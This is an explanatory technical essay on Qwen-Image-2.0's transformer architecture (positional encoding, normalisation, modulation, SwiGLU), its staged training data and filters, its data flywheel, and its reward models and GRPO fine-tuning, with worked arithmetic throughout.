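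Reference pictures add a lot of computation either way. A 2048 by 2048 picture takes 4,096 tokens at the lower of the two counts that the new autoencoder allows. With a 1,000-token prompt, generating from text then involves 5,096 tokens and 26 million token pairs per layer. One full-size reference picture raises that to 84 million pairs, and three raise it to 302 million.

### Attention, and one set of weights or two

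The transformer is a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention layer, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Each layer adds its result to the token's existing numbers, so a block adjusts the token instead of replacing it.

In attention, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The software multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for the pair. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token that supplied the query then receives the weighted average of all the values. An image token located where a poem's third character belongs can therefore take information from the text token for that character,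 and from neighbouring image tokens about the size and style of the brushwork.

The original MMDiT processes text tokens and image tokens in two "streams" with separate weights, and combines them only in the attention calculation. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* calls the first Qwen-Image model a "standard double-stream MMDiT". *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, lists 60 dual-stream blocks for the editing version, Qwen-Image-Edit. FLUX.2-dev instead combines 8 dual-stream blocks with 48 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for text and images.

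Zhao and colleagues instead describe a "unified stream" and a "shared transformer backbone". This could mean that text and image tokens now share weights, or only that they share a sequence, as they already did in the first model. The change of wording and the drop in the model's size both suggest shared weights.

### MSRoPE: positions for text and image tokens

Attention by itself ignores order. If someone shuffled the tokens, every pair would get the same score as before, and the network couldn't tell the top of a picture from the bottom. Most current transformers solve this with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, regards each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the contribution of one pair to the score is

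|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (m − n) · θ)

where φ is the angle between the arrows before rotation and θ is the rotation per position. Only the difference m − n matters. If θ is 30 degrees and φ is 0, tokens at positions 5 and 3 get a factor of cos 60° = 0.5, and so do tokens at 105 and 103.

A position in a picture has two coordinates, so some pairs rotate according to the row and others according to the column. Text has only one coordinate, so a model that processes text and images in one sequence needs a rule for where to place the text. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Multimodal Scalable RoPE (MSRoPE), which the Qwen team developed for the first Qwen-Image. Image coordinates start at the centre of the picture. Each text token gets the same number for its row and its column, which places the text on a diagonal leading away from the picture.

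Here is the layout for a picture of four by four tokens with a prompt of two tokens:

| Row \ column | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | image | image | image | image | | |
| **−1** | image | image | image | image | | |
| **0** | image | image | image | image | | |
| **1** | image | image | image | image | | |
| **2** | | | | | text 1 | |
| **3** | | | | | | text 2 |

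Neighbouring text tokens differ by one row and one column, so their positions relative to each other work as they do in an ordinary language model. No text token shares a row or column with the picture.

Seedream 3.0, an image model from ByteDance, also centres the picture but treats the text as a single row. In this example, its two text tokens would be at row 0, columns 2 and 3, where the picture's row 0 would continue if the picture were wider. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* argues that this makes the text hard to distinguish from image tokens in that row, and that no other row is an obviously better choice. Placing the text along the diagonal avoids this problem.

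The Qwen team says the centring also helps the model scale to new resolutions. This argument is weaker than it looks, because rotary scores depend on position only through the differences between tokens' positions. Moving the origin therefore doesn't change the scores between two image tokens, and any benefit has to come from the position of the text relative to the image.

When a sequence contains several pictures, row and column aren't enough to tell their tokens apart, because each picture has a token at row 0, column 0. The first model's software therefore uses a third axis for the picture's index. Each attention head (one of 24 attention calculations that run side by side) has 128 numbers, which the software divides into 56 for the row, 56 for the column and 16 for the index. Zhao and colleagues mention support for several interleaved pictures but don't explain how the new model numbers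 them. Keeping the third axis would be the simplest solution.

### Normalising queries and keys

The Qwen team lists three features that keep joint training on text and images stable. One of them limits the size of attention scores. Queries and keys can grow during training, and the larger scores they produce can make the softmax weights very uneven. If the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 20, 10 and 0, the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.99995 for the first token and almost 0 for the others. Nearly all the information then comes from the first token, and small changes to the scores barely affect the result, so training gets hardly any signal for correcting them.

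The remedy is to rescale each query and key before computing the scores, using root mean square normalisation, or RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(q) = g · q / √(mean of q²)

For the two-number query (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5 and its root is 3.54, so dividing by the root gives (0.85, 1.13) if g is 1. The query (30, 40) gives the same result. In a head with 128 numbers, again with g at 1, a normalised query or key has a length of √128, about 11.3, so the dot product of the two is at most 128. Attention divides this by √128, so no score can exceed 11.3. Training can raise this limit by increasing the learned factors in g.

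This is the best understood of the three features, and it isn't new in Qwen-Image-2.0. The first Qwen-Image also used RMSNorm on queries and keys, and a different method, LayerNorm, everywhere else. Zhao and colleagues don't show a training run without RMSNorm on queries and keys, but the arithmetic makes its benefit plausible, and many other large transformers use it.

### Modulation without an offset

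The network has to behave differently at different noise levels, and diffusion transformers usually achieve this through modulation. A small network converts t into factors α and offsets β, and each block applies them to its tokens:

h′ = αh + β

Zhao and colleagues remove the offset and keep only the multiplication:

h′ = αh

They call α and β scalars, though in the usual design each of a token's numbers has its own α and β.

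Suppose one number is 0.1 in one token and −0.1 in another, with α = 1.5 and β = 4. The conventional formula gives 4.15 and 3.85, which are both large and nearly equal. Without the offset β, the results are 0.15 and −0.15, which differ in sign. The offset adds the same amount to every token, so if training makes it large, it can obscure the differences between tokens. Removing it prevents this, but the network also loses a direct way to shift values that are close to zero.

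That rationale is a reconstruction, because the technical report doesn't explain what went wrong with β. Its introduction lists "bias-free modulation" among the features that stabilise training, and its description of the architecture gives the two formulas, but the report doesn't compare the two versions.

### SwiGLU and the claim about large activations

The third feature concerns the feed-forward layers. In a conventional one, a matrix expands the token to a longer list (12,288 numbers in the first Qwen-Image), an activation function such as GELU sets most negative values to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones unchanged, and a second matrix shrinks the list again. SwiGLU replaces the activation function with a product of two expansions:

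h = Φ₁(x) ⊗ σ(Φ₂(x))

Φ₁ and Φ₂ are learned matrices, and ⊗ multiplies the two lists number by number. σ is the SiLU function, z · sigmoid(z), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. The second expansion therefore works as a gate. If Φ₁ gives 3, the output is 11.8 when Φ₂ gives 4 and −0.2 when Φ₂ gives −4.

Zhao and colleagues observed that joint training on text and images can produce excessively large activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. They write that this makes neurons saturate early, meaning their outputs stop responding to changes in the input. They used SwiGLU "to alleviate this issue", but give no measurements of activations before or after the change.

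This is a surprising reason to choose SwiGLU, because multiplying two large numbers gives an even larger one. When both expansions produce the same value z, the outputs compare as follows:

| z | GELU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Research on language models supports this. *PowLU* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth and shows that a language model with SwiGLU develops many outliers during training. That paper proposes a competing function, so its case against SwiGLU may be biased, but other research has reached the same conclusion. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reviews earlier work that identified SwiGLU as an amplifier of outliers and used a rescaled variant, SmoothSwiGLU, to stabilize training runs that had been diverging.

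Those failures occurred in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits to save time and memory. The more precise of its two versions cannot represent anything above 448, and the product in the table passes that limit once z exceeds about 21. The 16-bit format BF16 has a far larger range, so the same activations wouldn't overflow. Zhao and colleagues don't state which format they used, but if it was BF16, as is common, they would have avoided the worst of these problems.

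Precision is only part of the explanation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes activations that grew extremely large in a few of the model's experts (parallel feed-forward networks, only some of which process each token). The inputs to the product, before the gate's SiLU, were about as large in these experts as in the normal ones. This is possible because two ordinary lists can give a very large product if their largest values fall in the same places. The developers added a safeguard to SwiGLU that clips activations above a threshold.

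SwiGLU became popular for its performance rather than its stability. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compared it with GELU in language models trained on 112 billion tokens. SwiGLU's extra matrix adds 50% more parameters to the feed-forward layers, so the researchers shortened the expanded list to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU averaged 42.95 on a set of tests, only 0.16 more than GELU's 42.79.

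The Qwen team's observation could still be correct for its own model. Gating lets a network switch a value off, or produce a strong response from two moderate inputs, so the network may not need such large weights. Switching to SwiGLU may also have worked only in combination with the new modulation. The team could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with GELU and one with SwiGLU, and comparing their largest activations.

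### Where large activations come from in image models

Language models are an imperfect guide here, because large activations follow a different pattern in diffusion transformers. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) found them at the same few positions in every image token's list of numbers. In Flux, the Black Forest Labs model family, these were positions 154 and 1446. In language models and in transformers that classify images, large activations tend to appear in particular tokens instead.

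The same study found that the residual scaling factor is also large in these places. This factor is a part of modulation that multiplies a layer's output before the block adds it to the token. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) similarly found that the scaling factor controls the large activations and that their size depends mainly on the timestep t. Changing the text had a negligible effect.

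This doesn't refute the Qwen team's account, which is about what happens when a network trains on text and images together. A finished model's response to different prompts is another matter. Still, it points to modulation as the place to look. Removing β leaves the multiplication intact, and multiplication is what these two studies connect with the large values. (Both the studies and the Qwen team use the letter α, but the Qwen team's α is the factor in h′ = αh, and its report doesn't discuss residual scaling separately.)

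It is also doubtful that an image model should get rid of such activations. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) ties them to fine detail in the generated picture. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) concludes that they play a central role in generation and can transfer meaning from one prompt's picture to another's. The 2025 study of visual correspondence, however, found that they vary little across the picture and so carry little local information. These findings can all be true, because a value that is the same everywhere can still control how later layers draw detail.

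Large activations make a model harder to compress to fewer bits or to distil into a faster one, and Alibaba did distil this model. The sensible aim would be to prevent runaway growth while keeping the useful large values. Without measurements, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether SwiGLU does this in Qwen-Image-2.0.

### How large the transformer is

Zhao and colleagues don't give the transformer's parameter count, number of blocks or width. The closest they come is a sample prompt for a Beijing street scene, in which a delivery rider's back carries the slogan "smaller model, faster speed" in Chinese. The 7 billion figure comes from launch coverage. The Decoder also reported that the Qwen team attributed the reduction from 20 billion to months of work merging previously separate lines of development. This confirms that the model shrank but explains little, because merging a generation model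 with an editing model turns two networks into one, and *VBVR-Pro* lists the old editing model alone at 20 billion parameters.

The first model's published settings show where the savings could come from. It has 60 blocks and a width of 3,072. In each block, each stream has four attention matrices of 3,072 by 3,072 and two feed-forward matrices that are four times as large. The standard form of modulation adds six more matrices of the smaller size per stream, which compute the scaling factors, offsets and residual scaling for the block's two layers. Altogether:

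| Part of the first Qwen-Image transformer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward, image stream | 6.8 billion |
| Attention and feed-forward, text stream | 6.8 billion |
| Modulation, both streams | 6.8 billion |
| Total | 20.4 billion |

The total matches the published 20 billion. A third of these parameters are for modulation, which only passes the noise level to the blocks. Removing the offsets would save about 2.3 billion parameters at this size. A model of the same depth and width with one set of weights for text and images, and very few modulation parameters, would have about 6.8 billion parameters. That closely fits "7 billion" and "unified stream", but a narrower or shallower dual-stream model could also have 7 billion.

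Qwen-Image-2.1 gives indirect support. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that it has 7 billion parameters and generates images in less than 30 seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on such a card, but 20 billion would need 40. Qwen's page for the fast version, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, lists a separate software class, QwenImage21Pipeline, which suggests that 2.1 isn't just a smaller copy of the first model. None of this proves that 2.0 has the same configuration as 2.1.

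The 7 billion parameters almost certainly exclude the text encoder. *Qwen-Image-2.0*, a page on the developer site Lablab, describes the model as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL encoder and a 7-billion-parameter "diffusion decoder", which is the image transformer. Lablab is a third party, but the split matches how people distribute version 2.1. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed edition for home computers, contains only the image transformer, so users have to download Qwen3-VL and the autoencoder separately.

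On these figures, the encoder and transformer together shrank from 27 billion parameters to about 15 billion, a reduction of 44%, compared with 65% for the transformer alone. The smaller transformer matters most for speed. The encoder takes up more memory than the transformer, needing 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The two don't fit together on a 24-gigabyte card, so the software has to compress them or unload the encoder before denoising begins.

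## The training data and the stages of training

The transformer's weights start as random numbers, so all its ability to make images comes from its training examples. Zhao and colleagues used two kinds of examples. A text-to-image (T2I) example is a picture with a caption. An editing (TI2I) example consists of one or more source pictures, an instruction, and the picture that should result.

### Captioned pictures, edits and synthetic images

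The captioned pictures include photographs, graphic design, art and synthetic imagery. Zhao and colleagues added slides, posters and rendered graphics, which teach layout better than photographs do. They don't give the size of the collection. For the first model, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* mentions billions of image-text pairs. About 55% showed nature (a category that included objects, cities and food), 27% showed design, 13% showed people and 5% were synthetic.

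Software made the synthetic images by placing text on plain backgrounds, on objects such as paper or wooden boards in realistic scenes, and in slide and interface templates. These images gave the model practice with rare Chinese characters. The team excluded pictures generated by other AI models because they had visual flaws and distorted text.

It is unclear whether Qwen-Image-2.0 follows the same rule, because Zhao and colleagues add "Synthetic Data" partway through training to make the mix more diverse but don't define the term. The answer could matter because Lee, Millon and colleagues found in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that even a small share of AI-generated pictures biased their model's output. Such pictures are easier to learn than real ones, and the team believes they limit the quality a model can reach.

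Editing data is hard to collect without synthesizing some of it, because few people publish a photograph alongside a version with only one detail changed. The single-image editing examples for Qwen-Image-2.0 cover changes to attributes, backgrounds, style and text, as well as restoration. The multi-image examples teach the model to keep a subject consistent, transfer a style from one image to another, or merge several images into one.

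Zhao and colleagues list consistency between source and target as a guiding principle, but describe no filter that checks it. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Mage team on a 4-billion-parameter image model, shows how much such a check can remove. The team used three copies of a vision-language model, each prompted differently, to judge whether an edit followed the instruction and left the rest of the picture unchanged. An example passed if at least two of the three approved it. About 20 million of the roughly 50 million examples from public datasets passed, as did 25 million of the 40 million that the team had synthesised.

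### Four captions for one slide

Zhao and colleagues use four types of caption. Suppose a slide has the title "From cherry to cup" above five boxes in a row, with arrows from each box to the next. Another arrow, with the label "too sour", leads from the fourth box back to the third. These invented captions follow the team's descriptions of the four types:

| Type | Possible caption |
|---|---|
| General | A cream-coloured slide about making coffee, with the title "From cherry to cup". Five brown boxes form a row across the middle, with arrows between them. |
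| Text | Title at top centre in large dark serif letters: "From cherry to cup". Below, in white capitals from left to right: "PICK", "DRY", "ROAST", "TASTE", "PACK". Small red label over a curved arrow: "too sour". |
| Knowledge | A slide about coffee processing. Coffee beans are the seeds of a fruit called a cherry. Roasters taste a sample of each batch, and sourness can mean that the roast was too light. |
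| Structured | Boxes: Pick, Dry, Roast, Taste, Pack. Arrows: Pick → Dry, Dry → Roast, Roast → Taste, Taste → Pack, Taste → Roast ("too sour"). |

The structured caption makes the backward arrow unambiguous. Prose could also do this for five boxes, but for thirty it would be long and easy to misread. The knowledge caption connects the picture to facts it doesn't show. For the first model, captions from websites partly served this purpose, since they often named a plant or cartoon character that the captioning model didn't recognise.

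If a caption omits words that appear in the image, such as "too sour", training teaches the model to draw text that isn't in the prompt. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) warns that missing or inaccurate text in the captions of slides, diagrams and screenshots can substantially weaken the match between prompt and image. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues run text-recognition software and give its output to the captioning model.

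They also found that long captions made training converge faster and lowered the loss. The lower loss alone proves little, because a detailed caption fits fewer pictures and so makes the right one easier to predict. They kept some short captions because users often write short prompts. Zhao and colleagues also vary caption length, but they don't report training a model without any of the four types. The text captions probably contribute a lot to the model's lettering, though nobody outside Alibaba can separate their effect from that of the synthetic text or the larger training run.

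### Six data stages and their filters

The team prepared the data in six stages:

| Data stage | Resolution | New data | New filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Captioned pictures | Broken files, resolution, duplicates, sexual or offensive content, rotation, entropy, caption match, caption length |
| 2 | 256 | Editing examples | None listed |
| 3 | 512 | Synthetic data | None listed |
| 4 | 512, 1024 | Higher-resolution pictures | Resolution, image quality, aesthetics, compression damage |
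| 5 | 512, 1024, 2048 | 2048-pixel pictures | Resolution |
| 6 | Target high resolutions | Curated selection for fine-tuning | Earlier filters with stricter thresholds |

Entropy measures how much information a picture holds. *Lens* (2026), a report on another image model, bases it on how often each brightness level occurs. A picture in a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 levels equally often has 8. Zhao and colleagues remove pictures at both extremes, which tend to be blank images and noise. They use CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers, to check that captions match their pictures, and discard pairs whose lists are too dissimilar.

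The aesthetic filter is more contentious. Lee and colleagues argue that quality and aesthetic scores have a built-in bias, because they may mark down a photograph for blur that was an artistic choice. Lee and colleagues therefore use the scores only to remove extremely poor pictures. Zhao and colleagues use theirs to select appealing ones, but don't give the cut-off. One of their test prompts asks for a couple in front of a train with strong motion blur, the kind of picture that a strict sharpness filter would remove from the training data.

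### Three training phases

The training itself had three phases. Zhao and colleagues don't match them to the data stages explicitly, but the resolutions make the correspondence fairly clear:

| | Pre-training | Continual pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stages | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6 |
| Steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | About 10,000 |
| Resolutions | 256, 512 | 512, 1024, 2048 | 512, 1024, 2048 |
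| Batch size | 32,000, 16,000 | 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 | 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 |
| Generation to editing | 90:10 | 70:30 | 70:30 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Samples implied | 11.2–22.4 billion | 1–4 billion | 40–160 million |

Each training step adjusts the parameters once, based on a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. The last row of the table shows the number of steps multiplied by the smallest and largest batch sizes. For pre-training, that gives 700,000 × 16,000 = 11.2 billion samples if every step ran at 512 pixels, and 22.4 billion if every step ran at 256. The true number is in between because the team used both resolutions, but the team doesn't say how many steps ran at each.

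These figures count samples, so a photograph used ten times counts as ten. Other recent training sets are far smaller than 11 billion. Lens used about 800 million pictures after filtering, the Mage team kept about 1.3 billion, and *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026), a paper on designing training data for image models, describes a collection of 440 million. With collections that size, the generation part of Qwen-Image-2.0's pre-training (10 to 20 billion samples) would use each picture between 8 and 46 times on average. Repetition is less wasteful than it sounds, because each use of a picture has different noise and sometimes a different caption.

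Data stage 1 has no editing examples, so the 10% in the 90:10 ratio must be either an average over the whole phase or the share after editing began. If it is an average and stage 1 took up half of the samples, editing made up 20% of the rest.

### Why resolution rises gradually

A 2048×2048 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 256×256 one, so with the same patch size it has 64 times as many tokens and about 4,100 times as many token pairs. A network can learn what a bicycle looks like, or that "left of" refers to position, from small images with much less computation, so Lee and colleagues spent most of their computing on the low-resolution stages.

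It is less certain that the Qwen team did the same. If the batch sizes follow the order of the resolutions, the batch halves each time the number of pixels per picture quadruples:

| Resolution | Pictures per step | Pixels per step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32,000 | 2.1 billion |
| 512 | 16,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 1024 | 8,000 | 8.4 billion |
| 2048 | 4,000 | 16.8 billion |

Pre-training then covered 1.5 to 2.9 quadrillion target pixels, and continual pre-training covered 1 to 4.2 quadrillion. The second phase used far fewer samples but may have needed more compute.

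Low-resolution images can't show long texts legibly. If a Chinese character needs about 16 by 16 pixels to be readable, a 256-pixel square holds at most 256 characters, even with no margins, so the "Orchid Pavilion" preface wouldn't fit. Training on such a page at low resolution would pair a precise transcription with an illegible image. Lee and colleagues hold back text-heavy images until the resolution is high enough, and the first Qwen-Image had filters for dense text and small characters. Zhao and colleagues list no such filters, but they built on the earlier pipeline and may have kept them.

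High-resolution pictures are also scarcer. The first model's team found that accepting only pictures of at least 1328 pixels would discard a lot of data and distort the mix of subjects. This is a good reason to keep 512- and 1024-pixel pictures in the later phases of Qwen-Image-2.0 too.

### Why the share of editing grows

The team raised the share of editing data from 10% to 30% to strengthen editing while preserving generation. Starting low makes sense because captioned pictures are more plentiful, and a model must be able to draw a dog before it can replace a cat with one. Small pictures also lack much of the detail an edit should preserve, such as a face or the pattern on a cardigan.

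Editing examples make up 10% of pre-training, or 1.1 to 2.2 billion samples, and 30% of continual pre-training, or 0.3 to 1.2 billion. The larger share in continual pre-training therefore doesn't necessarily mean more examples, and most of the editing training may have taken place at low resolution.

The Mage team tested one part of this reasoning by training its editing models with and without generation data. The data made little difference to the ordinary model, which scored 4.34 out of 5 on ImgEdit, a general editing test, either way. The four-step version's score rose from 4.20 to 4.38 with generation data, and its four other editing scores also improved, some only slightly. These results support mixing the two tasks but don't show which ratio is best. The Mage team used half editing data at first and two thirds later, but for a separate editing model. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses the same parameters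 for generation and editing, so a lower share of editing data is reasonable. Zhao and colleagues don't report comparing their 30% share with any other.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The third phase is short and meant mainly to make the pictures look better. The team sampled from many categories, applied strict filters and selected examples by hand. The learning objective can stay the same, because a narrower, more attractive set of examples is enough to shift what the model draws by default.

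Later training can make the model forget rarer things it learned earlier. Zhao and colleagues lowered the learning rate to prevent this. Adam, the optimisation method they used, typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in each step. If the rate stayed constant within each phase and every step pushed in the same direction, a parameter could move by roughly 70 during pre-training (700,000 × 0.0001), 5 during continual pre-training and 0.1 during fine-tuning. Real parameters move much less because the steps partly cancel out, but the 700-fold difference between the first and last phases explains how fine-tuning can change the style without erasing much else.

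Developers disagree about how much data this phase needs. Lee and colleagues used a small, hand-picked set and found that, once there is enough data, quality matters far more than quantity. The Mage team used 150 million pictures. The 40 to 160 million samples for Qwen-Image-2.0 could be a huge collection used once or a small one used hundreds of times.

### The data flywheel

Zhao and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", a largely automatic system that collects the model's failures and uses them to improve the next version. Failures come from standard tests, targeted searches for bad results, and user feedback. The system attributes each failure to one of three causes and chooses a remedy to match:

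| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The model saw too few similar examples | Add training data |
| Reinforcement learning did not correct the behaviour | Adjust the reward signals |
| The model has the ability, but the prompt was unclear or misunderstood | Improve the Prompt Enhancer's rewriting |

Suppose a user asks for a hurdy-gurdy player and gets a man with a violin. The system first has to work out why, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain how it does this. A few simple tests would help. If the model draws the instrument correctly once the prompt mentions a crank and a row of keys, the Prompt Enhancer should add such details. If the original prompt sometimes produces a hurdy-gurdy and sometimes a violin, the model can draw both, and a reward that penalises the wrong instrument could make the right one more common. If every attempt fails, missing knowledge is the likely cause.

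In that last case, a retrieval engine searches the training data for similar examples. Because it represents each item as a list of numbers, with related items close together, it can find pictures of hurdy-gurdies even if their captions use another name. If there are very few examples, the system collects related prompts and produces variations, such as a hurdy-gurdy on a table or in a medieval painting. People then review and filter the new data, which is the only manual work in the process. The next round of training includes this data, and the process starts again with tests of the updated model.

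Zhao and colleagues don't fully explain where the flywheel's training pictures come from. For generation, the engine retrieves and varies text prompts, but the model can't learn what a hurdy-gurdy looks like from a prompt without a matching picture. For editing, the engine retrieves instructions and starting pictures, but not the finished edits. If another AI model supplies the missing pictures, the flywheel brings in the kind of data that the first Qwen-Image team avoided.

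The team behind that first model had already used error analysis to find weak categories, then searched for more pictures to fill the gaps. The new system automates this and adds two other remedies. It could save a lot of work, especially if it keeps the team from collecting data to fix a problem that lies in the prompt. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how many rounds they ran, how often the system identified the right cause, or how scores changed after a round. A fair test would train one model on the new data and another for the same number of steps on the old data, then compare them on failures that neither had seen.

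### What the Mage team discloses

The Mage team's report, published two months later, covers similar data work and gives many of the missing figures:

| | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Mage-Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned pictures before filtering | Not given | About 10 billion |
| Captioned pictures after filtering | Not given | About 1.3 billion |
| Pictures per stage | Not given | 1.2 billion at 256 pixels, 600 million at 512, 300 million at 1024 |
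| Editing examples | Not given | 90 million before filtering, 45 million after |
| Captioning model | Not named | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct |
| Filter thresholds | Not given | Given for each stage |

*JoyAI-Image* (2026) publishes its thresholds stage by stage, as the Mage team does. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), which describes a fully open training recipe, also gives exact cut-offs for resolution, file size, aesthetics and quality.

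When a report gives the thresholds for its filters, outsiders can work out what the model rarely saw in training. The Mage team rejects pictures with more than five separate regions of text, or with text over more than 30% of their area. The coffee slide has seven regions (a title, five boxes and a label), so these filters would reject it. The team adds synthetic pictures of text to compensate, but these go through the same filters. Alibaba promotes Qwen-Image-2.0 for making slides, so its filters presumably let many more slides through. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the report doesn't give the thresholds.

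## Reinforcement learning from human preferences

After fine-tuning, Qwen-Image-2.0 predicts velocities well, but people may not like its pictures. A sixth finger on a small hand affects few of the numbers in the latent, so it adds little to the squared error. A slightly wrong shade across the whole sky can add more, even if nobody would notice it. The model also learns to imitate its training pictures, including the dull ones. Xu and colleagues name composition, texture, faithfulness to the prompt and consistent style as qualities that people care about but the training objective doesn't directly measure.

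In reinforcement learning, the image model makes several pictures from one prompt, a second network called a reward model scores the finished pictures, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model learns from human ratings, so the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most earlier work on image models trained only small add-on matrices and left the original parameters unchanged. The Qwen team set out to train the full model, with several rewards at once, for both generation and editing.

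### The reward models

The June report describes five rewards:

| Reward | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Generation | Whether the picture matches the prompt |
| Aesthetics | Generation | Composition, lighting, texture, overall coherence |
| Portrait | Generation | Attractive faces, correct anatomy, realistic skin and hair |
| Instruction following | Editing | Whether the requested change took place |
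| Face identity | Editing | Whether a person still has the same face |

The first four come from Qwen vision-language models that the team fine-tuned to reason in writing before giving a score. The aesthetic model scores beauty, while the alignment model checks the picture against the prompt in order of priority: the right objects in the right number, then their attributes, then their positions, then actions and poses. A picture that fails the first check gets a low alignment score however good the rest is, so a beautiful photograph of two red cups can't score well if the prompt specifies three.

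The team added the portrait reward because general aesthetic scores were not enough for pictures of people. It penalises errors such as wrong finger counts and distorted features, but it also rewards facial attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. Xu and colleagues don't describe the people who rated the faces, so outsiders can't tell whose taste the model learned.

For editing, the instruction-following model takes the original picture, the instruction and the result. It splits the instruction into core and secondary requirements and checks the result against each. This model and a general consistency check tended to miss small changes to a face, so the team added a separate face-comparison network. Such networks usually convert each face into a list of numbers and measure how similar the lists are.

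Neither report lists a reward that reads the text in a picture and compares it with the prompt. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such a reward to raise the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2.5-billion-parameter image model, from 59% to 92%. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the alignment reward has to cover spelling along with everything else.

### Scoring single pictures or ranking pairs

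Human raters can teach a reward model in two ways. In pairwise training, a rater sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each picture a score R, and training minimises

loss = −log(sigmoid(R_better − R_worse))

The sigmoid function turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model gives the better picture 3.5 and the worse one 2.5, the difference is 1, its sigmoid is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same loss as 2 and 1, and the model doesn't have to learn whether either picture is good.

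The Qwen team's reward model outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 5, and its reward R is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a score of 2, 0.3 for 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.1 for 5 give R = 3.6. In pointwise training, a rater gives each picture a score y from 1 to 5, and the loss is (R − y)².

To compare the two methods, Xu and colleagues collected a dataset of each kind, trained a reward model on each, and used each model for reinforcement learning. They found that the pointwise model led to better texture and fewer flaws, and adopted it for all their vision-language rewards. They attribute the improvement to absolute scores, which measure how good a picture is, whereas rankings show only which of two is better.

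The evidence for this is thin, consisting of example pictures for only three prompts (an autumn hillside, a lighthouse and a doctor). The datasets also differed in more than format. The pointwise raters scored quality and fidelity directly, whereas the pairwise raters judged faithfulness to the prompt first, then distortion, and only then texture and beauty. Some of the pairwise labels therefore had nothing to do with texture, which is what the team was comparing.

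### GRPO with four pictures

The Qwen team's training builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from work on language models. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general loop for flow models:

1. The model makes a group of pictures from one prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. The reward model scores each picture.
3. The software converts each score into an "advantage", which measures how far the picture is above or below the group's average.
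4. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage is

A = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four pictures score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3, so the differences from it are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing the differences by this gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training pushes the model towards the fourth picture and away from the first, and the middle two have no direct effect. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average as the expected score, instead of training an extra network to predict it as other methods do.

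GRPO clips its objective to keep a single batch from changing the model too much. Let r be the probability of producing a picture under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that made it. GRPO maximises the smaller of r · A and clip(r) · A, where clip keeps r within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. For the fourth picture, A is 1.41, so both products are 1.69 at r = 1.2. At r = 1.3, r · A rises to 1.83 but clip(r) · A stays at 1.69, so raising r above 1.2 doesn't increase the objective.

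Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences in score. If the four scores were 3.50, 3.51, 3.51 and 3.52, the advantages would again be −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, though the pictures are practically equal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". They found that pointwise reward models often give similar pictures nearly the same score, so training amplifies differences that may be meaningless. Training with one such model made their pictures oversaturated, and training with another made them unnaturally dark, while the scores kept rising. They instead compare every pair of pictures in the group and use each picture's share of wins as its reward.

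This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen team's conclusion, because the two teams tested different things. The Qwen team's pairwise model was trained on pairs but scored each picture separately during reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues' model compares two pictures directly. The Qwen team may have been right to prefer pointwise training for models that score pictures separately, but direct comparison might have given them better results.

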